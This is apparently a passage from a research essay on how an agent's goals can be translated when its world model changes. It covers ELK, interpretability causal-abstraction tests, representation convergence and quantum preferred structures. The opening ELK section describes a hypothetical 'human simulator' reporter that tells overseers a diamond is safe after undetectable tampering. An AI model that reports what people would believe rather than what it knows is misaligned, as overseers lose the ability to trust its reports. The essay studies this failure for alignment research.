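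Two kinds of reporter could pass the training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and restates it in human terms. A human simulator uses only the predicted video to work out what a person would believe after watching it. Both give correct answers in the training examples, where people can tell what happened. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera in a way that people could not detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

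The direct translator and the human simulator both map the predictor's states to states of the human world model. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the contest that followed the ELK report, warns that a search for any map between the two models may find the human simulator, because that map translates the observations correctly and then fills in the hidden facts by human reasoning. Under the human simulator, the goal of keeping the diamond safe becomes producing a video that would convince a person it is safe.

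The direct translator has to specify only how the predictor represents each human concept, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. This seems to make the direct translator simpler, but it may need to be longer for a larger and stranger predictor. Christiano and colleagues point out that the length of the human simulator depends on the human model and not on the predictor, so the direct translator could eventually become the longer of the two.

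One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally. The direct translator must contain the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only the rules that people believe the objects follow, and a rule such as "moves diagonally" is equally short for an object of five cells or a million. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator can therefore be shorter than the direct translator.

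Two further effects can help the human simulator:

- If the predictor already contains a good model of people, the human simulator can reuse it and needs fewer bits of its own.
- If people make mistakes when they label the training examples, the human simulator can reproduce those mistakes, while the direct translator needs a list of exceptions. For five mistakes among 10,000 yes-or-no answers, the list takes about 60 bits, so the direct translator would have to be about 60 bits shorter just to break even.

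Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising computation time. A human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude, while a direct translator may be able to reuse the predictor's calculations. But if the training questions are easy for people, imitation takes a fixed amount of computation, and translation could still be slower if the predictor is large enough. They find this counterexample less discouraging than the one against favouring short descriptions, and can't rule out training data that would give the direct translator a lasting speed advantage.

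One family of proposals in the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest compressed the predictor's state, in the hope that the result would contain enough to answer questions but not enough to reproduce the video. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The most efficient compression might first calculate what a person would believe, and then record only the details that distinguish the possibilities the person had in mind. This would discard everything people could not understand, and could also copy their mistakes. The organisers weren't sure that such a compression was practical to compute, and thought that the proposal did make a human simulator's task harder.

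These worst-case arguments show that the shortest reporter can be the wrong one, but not that it will be for a particular network. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The later method of Schwarzer and colleagues isn't one, because its guarantee requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones, and in the vault the dangerous cases are exactly those that people can't label from the video.

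### Languages in which categories are easy to find

Arbital suggests restricting the agent's models before looking for a map. If any program can serve as a model, the program that best predicts a webcam might simulate a distant universe in which a civilisation has a reason to predict the webcam's output. A map from that program to the number of diamonds in the agent's surroundings would have to find the civilisation and work out how its members think about diamonds, so it is unlikely to be short.

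Arbital's alternative is a "transparent prior", which gives weight only to models in a language that people can read. The language might describe objects, their causes and categories of similar things, and still be general enough to explain any computable stream of observations. Ideally, the simplest successful model would then contain diamond as one of its categories. Because the language would make the category easy to describe, the map could be a short program that finds it by its description, for example "things bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement". A designer could run the program again whenever the model changed.

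The language must not be too narrow. Arbital describes an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms, though it lives in a quantum universe. Its simplest explanation would be that a huge computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the computer. A more general language avoids this but may bring back the original difficulty, because a model with readable categories can still contain a simulation of an unreadable program.

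A commenter on Arbital's page objected that nobody should tie a goal to a particular description of the world. Whatever method the agent uses to learn what "programmer" refers to should keep working when its model of physics changes. This would be an advantage over a hard-coded definition, but the method would still need a way to choose between interpretations that fit the same experience, like the two reporters.

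Choosing the description language can also involve a value judgement. Arbital uses the example of chimpanzees, which can plan and feel empathy but don't have recursive language, the ability to build sentences inside other sentences. Suppose an old model contains only typical people and things that are clearly not people, and a new model describes minds by their abilities. Reading "person" as "has recursive language" excludes chimpanzees, while reading it as "can plan and feel empathy" includes them, and both readings could fit all the old cases. If the description language has a short word for recursive language, the first reading might take 4 bits and the second 12, which gives odds of 256 to 1 against counting chimpanzees as people. A description language with a short word for planning with empathy could give the opposite odds.

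Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about rewards and rationality that observation can't supply. Choosing a language can have the same effect as making such an assumption. *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* argues that any other principle used to select the measure of simplicity is at least as important as Occam's razor. Designers could deliberately choose a language that gives short names to the things people care about. But designers who disagreed about chimpanzees would then have to settle the disagreement when they chose the language.

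## What tests on neural networks show about rival maps

How often rival maps arise in practice is partly an empirical question, which researchers can study in neural networks. A network consists of layers of "neurons", each holding a number calculated from the numbers in the layer before. Researchers can read any of these numbers, or change them and run the network again. In a small enough network, they can list the candidate maps and count how many pass a strict test.

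These tests map a network's internal states to the variables of a simple algorithm, so the network is the detailed model and the algorithm is the coarse one. None of the tests involves a utility function, but they matter for goals because any ambiguity in the map would also make a goal stated over one of the algorithm's variables ambiguous.

### Swapping internal states between two runs

The usual test is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, then runs the base again with part of the internal state replaced by its value from the source run. If the map is right, swapping the corresponding variable in the algorithm should produce the same output. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree. It measures how close the algorithm comes to being a causal abstraction of the network.

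Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two neurons. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. It adds the two neurons' values and checks whether the sum exceeds 1.8. The paper compares this network with an algorithm that stores the first input in a variable V₁ and the second in V₂, then checks whether both are 1.

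Suppose we map V₁ to the first neuron and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping V₁ in the algorithm changes the stored pair to (1, 1), so the output becomes "true". In the network, the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94 in the base run, and the first neuron holds 0.60 in the source run. After the swap, the neurons hold 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The algorithm and the network agree on the other fifteen combinations of base and source, so the accuracy is 15/16, or 94%.

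The swap fails because the network's weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and then rotate back, every combination passes. Both tests use the same network and differ only in which maps they permit.

Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, a method that automatically searches for the best rotation. They tried it on a network trained to say whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning both matched or both mismatched. An algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results reached 100% accuracy with a rotation, but only 60% in a search over groups of neurons. A rival algorithm that stores the first object and computes everything else in the last step scored about 50%, which is chance. The test can therefore reject an algorithm even if it would solve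 the task equally well.

A map can score perfectly on swap tests and still misdescribe what a network stores. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, Geiger and colleagues found what looked like a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". It passed every swap, but a second rotation split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word, which showed that the model had stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

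### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two algorithms always give the same output but use different intermediate variables.

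The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They did not count swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a new reading.

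They also searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could hold their variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and the search found 159 maps with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, not counting redundant variants. This number is smaller, but it is stronger evidence because the maps pass a harder test. The circuits and their readings only have to match the network's ordinary behaviour, while the maps must also predict its output when activations from one input are swapped into its run on another.

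Some of the 159 maps place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Two locations for one variable can hold different values if something alters only one of them, as with the two door sensors that usually agree. A goal about the output would be safe because every map has to get the output right, but one about an intermediate variable, such as "at least one input is on", might have no counterpart in the rival algorithm.

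When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect maps from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect map, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. This fits the earlier point that an old model with more relations leaves fewer rival readings. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

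These are toy networks, and large language models may behave differently. Méloux and colleagues also tested a somewhat larger network that classifies handwritten digits as 0 or 1. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The whole network must contain at least as many if its earlier layers contain any valid circuit, which the researchers could not check.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

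Neuron groups and rotations are simple maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if a map can apply any invertible function to each layer's state. They proved that any network then maps perfectly onto any algorithm, given five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
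- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so its outputs agree with the algorithm's.

The last assumption means "any algorithm" covers only algorithms for the task the network already performs. The others are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

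Roughly, the proof works because each state reveals which input produced it. A complicated enough map can identify the input from the state, compute what the algorithm would do, and, after a swap, select a state that leads to the required output. The map then computes the algorithm itself, and the network only has to supply different states for different inputs. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs have the same flaw, because one part of each pair contains all the information.

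Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The algorithm records whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then names the other person. With flexible maps, the algorithm reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. These models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the experiment found such maps where the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

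Training reduced how complex the map had to be. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex maps, with eight layers, were nearly perfect both before and after that point. As training went on, maps with one or two layers also reached 100% accuracy. Linear maps, which only combine the neurons' values in fixed proportions, came close to that only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own success at the task.

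This is good evidence for limiting the complexity of maps. A perfect map existed before the network had learned anything, so finding one reveals little about what the network learned. The success of a simple map does seem to reflect that learning. Geiger and colleagues had found something similar when they used rotations as maps. On untrained networks, accuracy stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small and rose only when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

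It is hard to decide how complex a map should be allowed to be. Some networks appear to store information in ways that linear maps miss, so a strict limit could exclude the right map. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively persuasive but say they can't formally justify the preference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did, which suggests that even linear maps can compute part of the answer themselves.

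Another way to check a map is to test it on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training data, its accuracy was low. A designer could reject such a map without deciding how much complexity to allow. But this test requires knowing the right answers in the new cases, and nobody knows them in the example of the vault with the diamond.

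### Parasite features

Limiting maps to linear ones still allows some false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that handles English grammar correctly, using "is" after "key" and "are" after "keys". They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's output. Yet a linear map can make the subject's gender seem to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

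A small calculation shows how. Let the gender neuron hold −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let another quantity, number, hold −1 when the model is about to write "is" and 1 when it is about to write "are". Both subjects are singular. Now describe the state by two new coordinates, gender and "number minus gender", and swap only the gender coordinate:

| | Gender | Number minus gender | Number |
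|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −1 | 0 | −1 ("is") |
| Source: "the woman" | 1 | −2 | −1 ("is") |
| Base after the swap | 1 | 0 | 1 ("are") |

The swap keeps the difference at 0 while gender rises to 1, so number must also rise to 1. If the second coordinate had been number itself, the same swap would not have changed the verb, so the link between gender and the verb comes entirely from the choice of coordinates.

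Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It needs one direction in the network's state that separates the inputs by some property, and another that steers the output. They prove that if the inputs form tight enough groups, some invertible linear map joins the two directions and passes the interchange test, whether or not the network connects them. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

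The extra neuron is unnecessary in real models, which already contain directions that track gender. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, Sutter and colleagues trained maps that apply a rotation and then a linear change to just two coordinates. Swaps from feminine to masculine sentences strongly shifted the model towards plural verbs, more than rotations alone did.

The second case is more plausible than English verbs agreeing with gender. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, so one might expect it to contain a variable for whether to carry a one. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying, while adding 18 and 11 doesn't, so swapping the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found one that worked.

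Sutter and colleagues then examined the two coordinates the map used. The direction that separated sums with carrying from sums without it was perpendicular to the direction that shifted the answer by ten. In a comparison case, where the verb does depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, the two directions could line up. They could also pair the carrying distinction with shifts other than ten, which would be odd if it were the model's own mechanism for carrying.

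Deleting the two coordinates lowered the model's arithmetic accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1%. This strongly suggests that the model doesn't rely on the two coordinates, though networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may represent carrying elsewhere, perhaps in a form that linear maps can't find.

### The dispute over illusions

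Researchers had been arguing about similar cases since 2023, when *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues) described an "interpretability illusion". The paper uses a toy network that has three neurons and outputs a copy of its input. Neuron A holds the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron B always holds 0, but if it held any other value, the network would add twice that value to the output. Neuron C holds the input and passes it to the output.

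With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along the direction that combines A and B equally raises each by 2. The rise in B increases the output by 4, to 5, the same result as if the swap had replaced the network's record of its input. But B is inactive in every normal run, when the input affects the output through C.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such cases as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also criticize the test used to detect illusions, which removes the part of a direction that later layers ignore and checks whether the swap still works. When applied to C alone, which both sides accept as genuine, the test leaves only 20% of the effect, with an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so it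 would wrongly reject the one neuron responsible for the effect.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, some of the supposed illusions had an interchange-intervention accuracy between 0% and 4.2%, although the model solved the task 91.6% of the time. They interpret the low accuracy as a failure to find any relevant structure, whether real or illusory.

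Their reply shows that the detection test is unreliable, but not that the direction combining A and B tells us how the network copies its input. *Parasite Features* objects instead to any map that joins directions the network uses independently, whether or not later layers ignore one of them. That seems a better criterion, but it is hard to apply. The paper gives conditions that should usually be enough to establish independence, but acknowledges that independence is difficult to define in a deep network.

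Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is partly about purposes, since a direction that lets people predict and control a network can be useful even if it misdescribes the mechanism. This defence works less well for a goal. An agent whose goal was to make the combined value of A and B high could succeed by raising A alone, which would not change the output. Nobody would notice the mistake in ordinary runs, because A always equals C in those runs.

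### Whether separately trained networks agree

Rival maps would be less of a concern if different networks tended to learn the same internal structure. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data, including images and text, converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable.

Some of the original evidence has not held up. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with a network's width even when there is nothing in common. Deeper networks also score higher because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. To measure these effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between 1,024 images and their texts and recalculated the scores.

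Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The correlation between the language model's ability and one standard measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure based only on whether two networks give an item the same nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the larger arrangement.

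*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two questions, because the overall measures depended on distances and the neighbour measure did not. The paper therefore compares the networks' minimum spanning trees, which join all the items using the shortest possible total length of links. Each tree covers the whole collection, but two trees can be compared by which items they link, without comparing the lengths. In all 204 pairings, the trees shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more.

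Agreement on distances was much weaker. You et al. reduced the credit for a shared link when the two networks disagreed about its length. The tree score kept 83.0% of its value under a lenient rule, but only 5.5% under a rule that removes almost two thirds of a link's credit when the lengths differ by 1%. The advantage of larger models also faded under stricter scoring, which is more informative than the drop in the total because stricter scoring is bound to lower the total.

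So different networks match fairly well in which things they represent as related, but much less in how closely. This should help to translate a goal about a clear category, such as dogs, but would help less with a goal that depends on a matter of degree, such as how much like a person something must be to count as one. The tests also started with images and texts that people had already paired, whereas an agent translating its own goal may have no such pairs beyond its observations.

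It is also unclear why the agreement arises. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists two of the proposed reasons: training favours simple structures, and fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows. The second fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that networks trained on more logic gates had fewer explanations. But similar designs may explain some of the agreement. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one measure, three language models of the same general design resembled each other more than any of them resembled a model of a different design. The nearest-neighbour measure did not show this difference.

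Most of this work uses images, video and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly begun to study convergence in models that predict the effects of actions. An agent would have to translate its goals between models of this kind.

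## Whether a quantum model singles out familiar objects

One of de Blanc's examples is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a set temperature. Its model consists of moving atoms, and its goal defines temperature by their motion, so it can average the kinetic energies of the atoms inside the region and convert the result to degrees. Then it adopts a quantum model, which in its barest form has no list of atoms, positions or speeds. Some physicists think one can work all of these out from the bare model. If they are right, the agent could translate its goal without any help from outside the model.

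### The contents of a bare quantum model

A quantum model describes the world by a state vector, ψ, which one can picture as an arrow of length 1 in a space with a very large number of dimensions. A table called the Hamiltonian, H, determines how the arrow turns over time:

ψ(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) ψ(0)

Here i is the square root of −1 and ħ is a constant of nature.

To write the arrow as a list of numbers, one has to choose perpendicular axes, called a basis. If the axes stand for the possible results of a measurement, the squared size of each number is the probability of the corresponding result. The textbook wavefunction is the list for axes that stand for the particles' positions. But nothing in the arrow itself shows which axes those are.

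A quantum state vector doesn't come divided into parts. Two particles with two states each have four joint states, so a state vector in four dimensions can describe them. There are infinitely many ways to treat the same four dimensions as two such particles, and each way is a division into subsystems. Two subsystems are entangled if one can't describe the whole by giving each its own state vector. The same four-dimensional state vector can be entangled under one division and not under another.

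### The case for recovering everything from the bare model

Carroll and Singh argued in 2019 that only the state vector and the Hamiltonian are fundamental, and that space, particles and everything else emerge from them. Part of the appeal, as with the structural view of goals, is that experiments reveal only relations between things, and that a preferred set of axes looks as suspect as an absolute state of rest.

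Forces also offer a clue to the right division, because they usually act between a few things at a time, as when two electrons repel each other. But under most divisions, a Hamiltonian would make nearly every subsystem interact with all the others at once. Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2019) therefore looked for divisions under which the Hamiltonian is K-local, meaning that no term in it involves more than K subsystems. Most Hamiltonians have no such division for small K, but Cotler et al. concluded that when one exists, it is almost always unique.

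Carroll and Singh used this result to build space. They treat the subsystems as points and join the ones that interact. They place two regions closer together when the regions share more mutual information, which measures how much the state of one reveals about the state of the other.

Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio (2025), in *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory*, set out the limits of the uniqueness result. The result covers only finitely many dimensions and subsystems of equal size. It also assumes that at least one local Hamiltonian has no rival local division, which Cotler and colleagues supported with numerical checks but did not prove. Some Hamiltonians do have rivals. For example, one can describe a certain row of magnets by the magnets themselves or by variables that include whether neighbouring magnets point the same way, and each interaction involves at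 most two subsystems either way. "Local" also has little to do with distance here, because an interaction between magnets a thousand places apart still involves only two subsystems.

The most important limit is that Cotler and colleagues call a division "unique" even if the Hamiltonian takes the same form under other divisions. They count all of these as equivalent, but a state can be entangled under one and unentangled under another. Suppose two particles start out unentangled and their interaction fully entangles them after one second. If we shift the division by one second of this evolution, the Hamiltonian keeps its form, but the starting state now counts as fully entangled. As Soulas and colleagues point out, this undermines the construction of space, because equivalent divisions can give different amounts of mutual information and therefore different distances.

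So the result supports the claim that the laws, given by a local Hamiltonian, almost always have only one local form. An agent that knew this form would know what kinds of parts the world has and how they interact, but not what state those parts are in.

### Why a useful structure can't be unique

Stoica (2022) proves in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* that the difficulty is general. For example, suppose a particle can be in a left-hand or a right-hand box, and the Hamiltonian moves it back and forth. It starts on the left, has even odds of being in either box after a quarter of a cycle, and is on the right after half a cycle.

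Now leave the arrow where it is and turn the axes instead, by the same motion that the Hamiltonian would give the particle. The Hamiltonian's table comes out exactly the same in the new axes, so they have as good a claim to be called "left" and "right" as the old ones. But the arrow now has a different meaning:

| How far the axes turn | Probability that the particle is on the left |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 |
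| One sixth of a cycle | 3/4 |
| A quarter of a cycle | 1/2 |
| Half a cycle | 0 |

If the goal is for the particle to be on the left, the expected utility can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which axes the agent adopts.

The trick works even if the two boxes differ, because H commutes with its own time evolution, meaning that applying H and the time evolution in either order gives the same result. Any other transformation that commutes with H and preserves lengths and angles would also work, and there are infinitely many of them.

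Stoica's general proof considers a rule that takes H and ψ and returns some structure, such as a set of axes, a division into subsystems or a three-dimensional space. The rule may use no other information. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Choose a transformation S that commutes with H, and apply the rule to the state Sψ instead of ψ.
2. Undo S on everything. H stays the same and Sψ turns back into ψ. The structure turns into one that satisfies all the rule's conditions for ψ.
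3. This structure is related to ψ exactly as the structure from step 1 was related to Sψ.
4. If the rule allows only one structure for ψ, this must be the one. The structure therefore can't reveal any difference between ψ and Sψ.

This is a continuous version of the earlier argument that a label-free rule can't choose between interchangeable states. Stoica calls a structure physically relevant if it can distinguish at least two physically different states that the Hamiltonian alone can't. The theorem is that a physically relevant structure is never unique. He ignores unobservable differences, such as a gauge transformation or a rotation of the whole of space, so the theorem also rules out a structure that is unique for all practical purposes.

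Some structures are unique, such as the Hamiltonian and the list of how much of the state vector lies at each energy. But these never change in a closed system, so they couldn't show whether a room was getting warmer.

Stoica also considers ordinary particles whose forces depend on the distances between them. One can define substitute positions and momenta for all the particles, and the Hamiltonian has the same formula in terms of the substitutes. Suppose the heating is on, and the region is at 15 degrees now and will reach 20 degrees in an hour. If the transformation is one hour of time evolution, the substitute atoms are already at 20 degrees. The laws fit both sets of atoms equally well, so an agent with only H and ψ would have no reason to act on one temperature rather than the other.

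One possible reply is that the rival structures are all approximately the same structure at different times. This is true of a finite system if no simple ratios hold between its energy levels, because time evolution then comes arbitrarily close to every transformation that commutes with H. One could then say that the bare model determines a whole history but not which moment is the present. Stoica doubts that this applies to our universe, which seems to need infinitely many dimensions and whose Hamiltonian has repeated energies and continuous ranges of energy. Even if it did apply, it would not settle for the agent whether the region is at 15 degrees or 20.

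### A proposed counterexample and the reply

Soulas and colleagues think that Stoica's argument doesn't show that a fixed pair of H and ψ has several suitable divisions, because applying S changes the state vector as well as the structure. They prove that such a pair can pick out a single division if all the energies are different and ψ has some component at every energy.

The construction first labels every vector without choosing any axes. Under the two conditions, every vector in the space is a weighted sum of ψ, Hψ, H²ψ and so on, so the weights can serve as its label. The construction then lists how entangled each subsystem should be for each label. If two divisions into subsystems both match the list, they agree on which vectors are unentangled. They are therefore the same division, because a transformation that keeps every unentangled vector unentangled can only act on the subsystems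 separately or swap them.

The theorem takes the number of subsystems and their sizes as given. It also doesn't guarantee that a division exists for a particular list of entanglement values, and most lists are inconsistent. Soulas and colleagues accept that such a list has less physical meaning than locality does, and present the result mainly as a proof of principle that could encourage a search for better criteria.

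Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, replies that his theorem rules out only structures that are both unique and physically relevant. He also objects that the new construction keeps entanglement constant over time, whereas in reality interactions change it. The construction's list includes an entry for ψ itself, the recipe in which one does nothing. If one repeats the construction an hour later with the same list, the new state gets the same entry, so the world is exactly as entangled as before.

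One could avoid this by carrying out the construction at one special moment and keeping the resulting division permanently, or by changing the list over time to cancel out the motion of ψ. Stoica argues that both amount to choosing the division by hand. A suitable list exists for any division, since one can start from the division and read off the entanglement values. He compares this to writing down the mass of the electron and then claiming that the mass has emerged. By his formula, specifying a division into two two-state subsystems takes 9 numbers, and specifying a division into ten takes 1,048,545.

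Both theorems can be true, because the one by Soulas and colleagues concerns a single state and a list someone has already chosen, while Stoica's concerns a rule that must work the same way for every state. Which matters more depends on the purpose. An agent replacing its model could use the moment of the change as the special moment, so needing one is not much of an obstacle. Needing the list is a more serious problem, because H and ψ don't favour any consistent list over another, and the agent would have to know the right division before it could write the list down.

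*No change in Hilbert space fundamentalism* (Stoica 2026) gives a more direct argument. Suppose two bare models describe the same reality whenever some transformation turns one into the other. Time evolution turns today's state vector into tomorrow's and leaves H unchanged, so today and tomorrow would be the same reality and nothing would ever change. Supporters of the bare model therefore have to give up either the claim that it is complete or the claim that models related by a transformation describe the same reality.

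A bolder response is to accept every reading and treat all the worlds they describe as equally real. Stoica objects that this would remove the link between our memories and the things we remember, since many of the readings would combine the same memories with different surroundings. The objection seems strong, because the evidence for quantum mechanics consists of records that people trust.

*Causality from the spectrum* (Kushwaha, Loizeau and colleagues, 2026) extends the search for preferred structures from the division into subsystems to the order of cause and effect.

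### What decoherence adds

Many physicists would say that decoherence already explains why the world looks classical. Suppose a dust grain is in a superposition of two places, "here" and "there", and air molecules bounce off it. A molecule leaves in a slightly different state depending on where the grain is, so the grain and the air become entangled:

(a·here + b·there) × air → a·here × air₁ + b·there × air₂

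One can detect a superposition through interference between its two parts, which weakens as the overlap between air₁ and air₂ shrinks. If each collision multiplies the overlap by 0.9, after 100 collisions it is below 0.00003 and the interference is practically undetectable. From then on, the grain behaves as though it were in one place or the other. A grain that starts in a definite place doesn't become entangled with the air in this way. States like this, which survive contact with the surroundings, are called pointer states, after the pointer on a measuring instrument.

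Decoherence selects positions in this example because the collisions depend on position. The collisions also leave separate records of the grain's position in different batches of air molecules, which makes that position a natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. *Branching States as The Emergent Structure of a Quantum Universe* (Touil, Anza and colleagues, 2024) proves a related uniqueness result about discord, the part of the correlation between two quantum systems that measuring one of them can't reveal. If there is no discord, the joint state of system and environment must have a branching form like the one above, and if there is only a little, the state must be close to that form.

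But these arguments assume a division into system and environment, such as a grain and the air around it. Without that division, there is no system for the environment to carry records of. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem similarly needs a prior division into separate observations. Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024), in *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds*, note that the theory of decoherence assumes a particular division, along with specially constructed Hamiltonians. They instead fixed a Hamiltonian, searched systematically for divisions under which the subsystems have pointer states, and found that one Hamiltonian can have several. Stoica describes the work as a partial, computer-assisted rediscovery of the ambiguity he had found in 2022.

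Rivals are easy to construct by hand. Suppose a closed system has four energy levels, 0, 1, 3 and 7. Let a "system" bit record whether the energy belongs to the pair {0, 1} or the pair {3, 7}, and let an "environment" bit record which member of the pair it is. If the system bit starts with a definite value, it keeps that value and never becomes entangled with the environment bit, whereas a superposition of its two values usually does become entangled. The two values are therefore pointer states. Pairing 0 with 3 and 1 with 7, or 0 with 7 and 1 with 3, works equally well, and each pairing gives a different stable bit.

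These bits cannot serve as a temperature because they never change. A better test would require variables to resist disturbance but still change over time, as the position of a thrown ball does. That would exclude many rivals, but by Stoica's theorem, no test that uses only H and ψ can leave exactly one such variable.

### What a goal about atoms needs

Standard quantum mechanics avoids the problem by adding to the bare model. It represents measurable quantities with tables called operators, and specifies which operators are each particle's position and momentum. Stoica argues that this assignment is a separate part of the theory and can't be derived from the rest. The assignment determines the division into particles. Soulas and colleagues cite a theorem by Zanardi and others that exactly one division fits if the measurable quantities are sorted by subsystem, quantities from different subsystems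 commute, and all the quantities together generate every operator.

Human physicists usually find a Hamiltonian by taking a classical formula for the energy and replacing its positions and momenta with operators, so they start with a translation of the classical terms into the quantum model. This fits Colthurst's claim that a discovery usually comes with its own map. An agent that learned to predict its observations with an unlabelled state vector would not start with such a translation.

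De Blanc's agent, however, can also use its sensors and motors, which stay the same when the model changes. The debate over the bare model concerns a single Hamiltonian for the whole universe, including any observers. An agent that treats its actions as choices from outside the model can have a different Hamiltonian for each action, and a transformation must then commute with all of them. In the example with two boxes, suppose the agent can also tilt the apparatus so that the left-hand box is lower. The turned axes give the correct table when the boxes are level but, in general, the wrong one when they are tilted. The only transformations that leave both tables unchanged have no effect on any probability, so the two tables together determine what "left" means.

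Sensors help in the same way if the agent knows which operator represents a thermometer's reading. A transformation that preserves both H and this operator also preserves everything calculated from them. If the thermometer interacts with neighbouring atoms, that includes some quantities belonging to those atoms, and then to their neighbours. A few well-understood instruments may therefore be enough to identify atoms in the model, including ones they never touch, provided the interactions reach that far and the model is accurate. But an agent that includes its own body in the model can no longer treat its actions as coming from outside. It first has to work out which part of the state vector represents its instruments.

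Once the agent has identified the atoms, it can calculate their average kinetic energy, leaving aside what to do if the state vector contains several outcomes at once. It then has to decide whether to keep defining temperature by that average. In classical physics, atoms stop moving at absolute zero, but in quantum physics they always keep some motion. Suppose each atom in a crystal vibrates at a single frequency, and the smallest amount of energy it can gain equals Boltzmann's constant times 300 kelvin. At a true temperature of 300 kelvin, the old definition gives about 325 kelvin. At absolute zero it gives 150 kelvin, so an agent that kept the old definition and had to hold the crystal at 100 kelvin would never stop cooling it.

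## What a goal about one outcome means when every outcome occurs

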